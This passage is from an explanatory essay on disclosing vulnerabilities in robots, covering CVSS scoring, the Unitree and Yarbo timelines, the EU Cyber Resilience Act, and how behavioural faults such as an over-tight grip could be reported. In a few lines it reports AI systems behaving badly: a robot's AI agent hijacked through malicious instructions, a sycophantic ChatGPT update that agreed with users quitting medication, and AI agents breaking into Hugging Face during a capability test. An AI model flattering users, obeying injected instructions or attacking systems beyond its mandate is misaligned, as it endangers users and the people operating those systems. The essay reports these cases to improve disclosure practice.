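capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. The first four values describe how easy the attack is: how near the attacker must be ($V$), how complicated the attack is ($K$), which access rights it takes ($P$) and whether a user has to help ($U$). The other three describe the damage, which can be to confidentiality ($C$, the attacker reads data), integrity ($I$, the attacker changes something) or availability ($A$, the device stops working). Each is 0 for no damage, 0.22 for some and 0.56 for serious damage.

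AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) rates confidentiality and integrity as seriously damaged and availability as undamaged. The two halves of the formula come to 2.07 and 5.18, which add up to 7.3 after rounding. The availability rating is odd. Andreas Makris, one of the flaw's finders, explained in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that their own demonstration restarted the robot. Rating availability as seriously damaged would have given 8.0, so the score depends on the judgment of the people choosing the ratings, even though the formula is exact.

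### What changed at Unitree

These are the dates of four disclosures, three about Unitree and one about Yarbo, which makes robots that mow lawns and clear snow.

| Flaw | Finder first told the maker | Published | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree, wireless set-up | 14 May 2025 | 20 September 2025 | Still missing on 7 October 2025 |
| Unitree, firmware updates | Never | 26 February 2026 | None at publication |
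| Unitree G1, cloud service and firmware | About May 2026 | 27 August 2026 | Cloud flaw closed by 6 August; no confirmed firmware fix at publication |
| Yarbo, remote access | 12 April 2026 | 7 May 2026 | Access disabled within about a day; lasting fixes later |

The people involved in the 2025 disclosure already distrusted each other. Makris had earlier found a hidden access route in the Go1, an older Unitree robot dog. *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (Axios, 2025) reports that Unitree blamed hackers who had illegally obtained a key, and said its newer models used a more secure version. The chair of a US House committee called the flaw a "direct national security threat".

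In May 2025, Makris and his colleague Kevin Finisterre reported a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take complete control of a robot. That robot could then take over others nearby. According to BeyondMachines' *Command Injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree Robots*, Unitree took two weeks to create an email address for security reports. On 20 July it told the researchers that a fix might take years. IEEE Spectrum reports that Unitree stopped replying that month, while BeyondMachines dates the end of contact to early September. The researchers published 129 days after their first message, which is longer than the 90 days that many people who find flaws allow. But in July Makris had already posted the encryption keys that the robots share, so some of the details were public much earlier.

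On 29 September, Unitree announced it had completed "the majority of the fixes". On 7 October, AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not fix this flaw. The researchers had reported four flaws, so both statements could be true, but an owner who read only the announcement might have thought the robot was safe.

Ignoring the researchers had consequences the following February, when Makris disclosed that Unitree's robots could not distinguish a genuine firmware update from an altered one. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) states that nobody tried to notify Unitree, because of "past hostility" to such reports. Makris released a tool based on the flaw the same day. NVD lists all of Unitree's products at the time as apparently affected. AHA! knew of no public way to get an altered update onto a robot without its owner noticing, which limited the danger. Even so, Unitree and its customers had no warning,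 so nobody could prepare a fix before the tool came out.

The next disclosure went much better. Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher, spent about three months examining the G1 and reported flaws, including one in Unitree's cloud service. Unitree closed the cloud flaw in about two months and paid Laflamme $5,000 (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). He called the collaboration close to ideal.

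The evidence supports the conclusion that Unitree learned to respond to vulnerability reports, but not that it learned to fix its robots quickly. A company can repair its own server once for every robot that connects to it, while a firmware fix has to work on each model and then reach each robot. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) could not confirm any fixed firmware version in late August. A stranger could no longer use the cloud service to unlock somebody else's G1, but the firmware flaws seem to have remained. Unitree's record on firmware therefore looks fairly similar in the two disclosures.

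Several things could explain the better communication. The first disclosure had drawn attention from the press and Congress while Unitree was preparing to sell shares to the public. In December 2025 another team said at a congress of the German hackers' association CCC that it could take over any internet-connected G1. A European reporting duty was due to start in September 2026. The researchers were also different. BeyondMachines reports that the first team had also pressed Unitree in 2025 about its use of licensed code, which may have made the company less willing to talk. The published accounts don't establish which factor mattered most.

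Unitree's bounties show that a company's priorities can differ from severity scores. Unitree paid $1,000 for a flaw rated 8.7 in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. It paid $4,000 for one rated 7.7 in VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack*. The second flaw scored lower partly because the attack is complicated, but someone near the robot can start it over Bluetooth, and Unitree presumably worried more about that.

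### Yarbo's quick repair

Makris also found the flaws in Yarbo's robot lawn mowers. A timeline by AHA!, reproduced by the Luxembourg security centre CIRCL, shows that he contacted the company on 12 April 2026 and published 25 days later, about a fifth of the time he had given Unitree. The flaws affected roughly 6,000 robots, according to Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open home network*. CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency, warns that an attacker could send commands to the whole fleet. Because the robots are lawn mowers, this is a risk to physical safety as well as privacy.

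Yarbo (2026) accepted the core findings and admitted that its first response had not reflected their seriousness. It first switched off the remote-access channels and reset passwords, then rebuilt the underlying system. A later update lists the firmware and app versions that give each robot its own credentials instead of ones shared across the fleet, so owners can check these against the versions on their own devices. Yarbo also adopted a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026), which took effect two days after Makris published. If the policy had been in place a month earlier, his report might have reached the right people the first time.

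A second researcher, Markus Lassfolk of the security firm Truesec, independently reported a flaw in Yarbo's app and cloud service to CISA, as MITRE's *CVE-2026-10557* (2026) records. CISA's coordinators knew of no attacks that used it. Two outsiders had found serious weaknesses in the same company's systems within months. Criminals can find such flaws too, and a maker that takes years to fix a secret flaw gives them more time to do so, which is the main reason for setting deadlines.

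### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act makes part of this custom law. Its reporting duties took effect on 11 September 2026, and most of its other rules apply from 11 December 2027 (Skadden, *Get Ready*, 2026).

The Act covers products with digital elements that connect, directly or indirectly, to a device or a network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. That includes a humanoid with Wi-Fi or a robot mower. Some products with their own rules, such as medical devices, are exempt, so a surgical robot might not be covered.

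A manufacturer must report any vulnerability in its product that somebody is actively exploiting and any severe incident that affects the product's security. The notification goes to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Ravia and Hammer, *EU Cyber Reporting Obligations Take Effect on September 11*, 2026), through a single website (ENISA, *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*). An early warning is due within 24 hours and the main notification within 72 hours (itcko, *Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026). For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available.

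Attackers could use the details of an unfixed flaw, and passing those details between national offices increases the risk of a leak. ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions a December 2025 regulation on when authorities may delay forwarding a notification.

The duty also covers robots sold before it began, including models the maker no longer supports. But makers have to report only what they know about, and Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) notes that they don't have to search their old products for problems. A maker that never checks its robots' logs for signs of intrusion will therefore have less to report than one that does.

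The reporting duty is also narrow. The Act's definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, quoted by ComplexDiscovery (2026), requires "reliable evidence" of a malicious actor. AHA! recorded only a demonstration for the 2025 Unitree flaw, and CISA's coordinators recorded no exploitation of the Yarbo flaw that Lassfolk reported. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) marks the 2026 Bluetooth flaw as absent from the list of flaws under attack. Even if the duty had been in force throughout, the makers would probably not have had to report any of these three flaws as actively exploited. A duty to handle vulnerabilities, which would address Unitree's "years", starts only in December 2027 and ends with each product's support period.

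The law may nevertheless be changing what companies do. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) appeared on 4 September, a week before the reporting duty began, and mentions the EU's vulnerability database. The company aims to acknowledge reports within five business days, assess them within ten, and provide a fix or workaround within 90 days where feasible. It promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and test only robots they own or have permission to use. AgiBot is the largest maker of humanoids, so its policy covers many robots.

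Other robot makers have adopted different parts of the process. UBTECH's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* also sets a target of acknowledging reports within five working days but offers no permanent bounty. The drone maker DJI pays for reports according to their quality and the vulnerability's actual security impact.

### Testing the norms on a hand that grips too hard

Suppose a care robot helps people out of chairs by taking their hands. About once in 500 times, its policy makes it squeeze hard enough to leave a bruise. Nobody has attacked the robot, so the Cyber Resilience Act's definition doesn't cover the fault. A physiotherapist notices it and wants to tell the maker.

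Many software flaws appear every time an engineer repeats the right steps, but a robot fault may appear only occasionally. Suppose a physiotherapist reports that a robot squeezed someone's hand too hard, and that this happens about once in 500 grips. If the maker's engineer tries the grip 100 times on a dummy hand, there is an 82% chance that nothing happens, and the company may close the report as unconfirmed. It takes about 1,500 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, which is 25 hours of robot time at a minute per try. Details from the physiotherapist would shorten the search. If the robot squeezes too hard once in 20 grips when the person wears a ring, about 60 tries with a ring give the same 95% chance. The company should therefore ask reporters for the circumstances, a rough count of how often the fault occurred, and permission to read the robot's log. It should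 not reject a report because the first few tries went well.

AHA! gave the 2025 flaw its own CVE number partly because engineers could fix it separately from the related flaws. A learned policy has no parts that can be fixed separately in this way. If a robot that grips hands too hard also crushes paper cups, nobody can tell from the weights whether this is the same fault. If retraining reduces the hard grips to one in 5,000, it is unclear whether the old number still applies. A number could instead refer to observed behavior, such as "excessive force on a held hand, policy versions 9 to 12". Two hospitals could still use it to discover that they have the same problem, and it would reach people the developer can't contact, such as anyone who downloaded the weights.

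Existing numbering bodies may not accept such a fault. AgiBot accepts reports about control algorithms and AI models, but not those "with no demonstrable security impact". VicOne, a security company that can assign CVE numbers, has a *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* that covers systems in which AI controls physical behaviour, including their decision-making and actuation logic. But the policy is about vulnerabilities, so the physiotherapist might have to show that an attacker could provoke the hard grip. The team at the CCC congress would not have this problem, because it took control of a robot by giving its AI agent malicious instructions.

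The hard grip reveals no data, changes none and leaves the robot working, so $C$, $I$ and $A$ are all zero. That makes the second half of the CVSS formula zero, and the rules then set the whole score to 0, even if the grip breaks someone's finger.

This is a deliberate limit of a system made for information security. Version 4 lets a robot's owner record that an attack could injure people, which can raise the score. VulnCheck's published score for the G1 doesn't use this option and rates the effects on other systems as none. Yet Laflamme showed that one captured G1 could attack another, and warned that an attacker could switch off collision detection on a robot weighing about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

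The home-robot maker ECOVACS (2024) publishes its own standard for rating vulnerabilities, and in 2018 the security firm Alias Robotics proposed a Robot Vulnerability Scoring System that adds physical safety to CVSS. The Alias system would help with a hijacked humanoid but less with a bad grip, because it still assumes an attacker. How often a failure occurs hardly matters when an attacker can pick the worst moment to cause it, but frequency is a large part of how serious a behavioural failure is.

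Suppose 1,000 care robots each hold 20 hands a day. If one grip in 500 is hard enough to bruise, the fleet bruises 40 people a day. If another fault breaks a wrist once in two million grips, it breaks one wrist every 100 days. Rating both faults on a single scale requires choosing how many bruises equal a broken wrist, and readers who see only a score such as 6.8 can't tell what was chosen. Publishing the rate and the worst plausible injury separately would be more useful.

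Patching the policy means retraining it, which requires regression tests and risks introducing new faults. A cap on grip force in the hand's own controller is closer to an ordinary software patch. Engineers can read the changed lines, test the cap on a dummy and perhaps install it within days. The cap could still cause harm if a person slips and the robot can no longer hold on. Yarbo's approach of first reducing the danger with something simple, then replacing the faulty part, also works well here. If no cap is safe, the maker can turn off the hand-holding function.

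**Publishing it.** Finders keep a vulnerability secret at first because publication helps attackers. Let $r$ be the number of injuries per day before publication, $k$ the share of them that a warning would prevent, and $m$ the extra injuries per day that people would cause on purpose with the published information. Publishing before the fix reduces harm if

$$k \times r > m.$$

For a hijacking flaw that nobody is using, $r$ is zero and waiting is sensible, at least until a deadline. Once criminals use the flaw, $r$ rises and the case for a warning is much stronger. The hard grip already injures 40 people a day, and hardly anyone would use a warning about it to hurt somebody. If half the carers followed the warning, it would prevent 20 bruises a day, so keeping quiet for the customary 90 days would allow 1,800 avoidable bruises.

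A robot maker should warn its customers as soon as it has good reason to believe a report of a dangerous movement, and take whatever time a safe fix requires. Warning them is harder if somebody can trigger the movement deliberately, for example with a printed sign, because the details could help an attacker. The maker can then tell customers to keep printed signs out of the robot's view, and withhold the wording that triggers the movement until it has a fix.

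If a policy fails one grasp in ten, the robot's maker can't afford to pay a bounty for every failure. It could instead pay for each new pattern of dangerous behaviour that someone demonstrates on a dummy and that exceeds the published force limits. Payment should never depend on an injury, because that would encourage people to test robots on each other.

### Reports about AI models

Developers of chatbots face the same difficulty, because a model's worst behaviour may not look like a security flaw. Dai and colleagues describe an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 that made it agree too readily with users, including those who wanted to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after complaints spread online. It took many similar complaints to reveal the problem, because one flattering answer would have proved little.

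Dai and colleagues conclude that disclosing flaws is not enough on its own. Bug bounties usually resolve one report at a time, so they could miss a pattern across many reports. Red teams, which attack a model on purpose to find its faults, often work before release and include only selected people. Dai and colleagues also cite Longpre and colleagues (2025), who set out a classification of ways to disclose flaws in AI systems and a sample reporting procedure. They think a good system would probably include much of this, along with a way to add up the reports and act on the total.

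In the American reporting system for vaccines, health authorities investigate if cases of heart inflammation after a vaccination exceed the number expected without it. Social media revealed problems with ChatGPT in a similar way, but this works only for problems that people enjoy sharing, and nobody is likely to film a robot gripping an elderly person's hand too hard in a bedroom.

### Security or product safety

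One argument for extending security norms to robot policies is that the line between security faults and policy faults is often accidental, as with the printed sign. Robots also resemble other connected devices in ways that matter for handling faults: small shops can afford them, they share software, and their makers can change them remotely. Outsiders with a Unitree G1, which costs about $20,000, have repeatedly found faults that Unitree missed. A researcher who finds that a robot grips dangerously deserves the same published contact, acknowledgement and protection from lawsuits as one who finds an open port.

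Supporters of the product-safety or aviation model can reply that security leaves too much to the maker. Unitree could tell researchers that a fix might take years and keep selling the robots. Under product-safety law, an authority can order a recall even if the maker disagrees, and an aviation regulator can ground every aircraft of a type until airlines have repaired it. Security also relies on skilled people who can find and prove a flaw, whereas the person with the bruised hand is a patient. A safety engineer would also consider from the start how often a fault occurs and what its consequences are, which CVSS leaves out.

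Most of this disagreement disappears if the two models are used for different jobs. Security's methods are better for getting a report from a stranger to the right engineer and then to every owner. Product safety is better for deciding whether a robot may keep working in the meantime, because someone other than the maker can make that decision. Aviation is the hardest to copy in full because it has a small number of large makers, trained pilots and professional maintenance, whereas anyone with enough money can buy a humanoid and put it in a shop window.

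A robot maker can start with little effort by adding a line to its disclosure policy that invites reports of dangerous behaviour, whether or not an attacker is involved. It can then send each report to both its security and safety teams. An authority could likewise accept reports about a robot policy without asking whether an attack was the cause, which the reporter usually can't know.

### Where security practice falls short

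Copying software security's rules wouldn't guarantee its results, which are themselves uneven. A published address for reporting flaws does little good unless somebody reads the reports and has the authority to act on them. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that before he published, he had tried to warn the Nottinghamshire police in Britain, who were testing a Unitree robot dog, but they didn't answer. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, said that Unitree and other manufacturers had ignored earlier reports.

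Some robots remain unpatched even after their maker finishes a fix. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent*, Unitree says its robots work offline by default. This protects them from attacks over the internet but also stops them from receiving updates automatically. Yarbo had to ask owners who kept their machines offline to connect them briefly. UBTECH's and AgiBot's acknowledgements won't help owners of models past their support period, which AgiBot excludes from fixes. A care home could easily use a robot for longer than its maker supports it.

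Some owners may not want the flaw fixed. Hackaday's *Unitree Humanoid Robot Exploit Looks Like a Bad One* (2025) reports that owners of the Go1 could use an earlier weakness to unlock expensive features without paying. The team at the CCC congress unlocked movements that Unitree had blocked on the cheaper version of the G1. An owner who relies on such a change has a reason to refuse updates, and may also have removed a limit that protected bystanders. Makers could reduce this problem for robot policies by keeping safety fixes separate from updates that add or remove features.

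Until a fix arrives, owners have to protect themselves. Mayoral-Vilches advised Unitree users to turn off Bluetooth and connect the robots only to an isolated network, and said one has to "hack the robot to secure it for real". A physiotherapist can't be expected to do that, but any owner can work around a bad grip, for example by offering the robot a padded handle instead of a hand.

### What companies publish after an incident

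Security advisories list what owners should install, but other developers learn more from a full account of what went wrong. Robot makers can follow a recent example from outside robotics. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. On 26 August, OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation.

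Publishing this way has two advantages. The organization that suffered the attack spoke first, so the company responsible couldn't decide whether the public would hear of it. Readers can also compare the company's account with one by outsiders. METR reported about 1,200 agents involved and over 70,000 messages and files exchanged, and offered an explanation of why the agents acted as they did. An outside investigator still depends on the records it gets to see, so a second report helps check the first but doesn't prove that both are complete.

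Of the robot makers described here, Yarbo has come closest to publishing such an account. A co-founder signed it, and it appeared a day after Makris's report, much sooner than OpenAI's did. In it, the company separates finished repairs from planned ones and explains which findings it disputes. But it doesn't state how many robots were affected or address whether anyone had misused the access. No independent investigation accompanies the account, though Makris's report fills part of that gap because he had no reason to protect the company.

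A maker's report on the kick in Xiangyang or the one in Urumqi could be short. It could state who or what was controlling the robot, which software version was running, how close the child stood and how many robots could make the same movement. An engineer at another company could use those four facts to check her own robots for the same problem in an afternoon.
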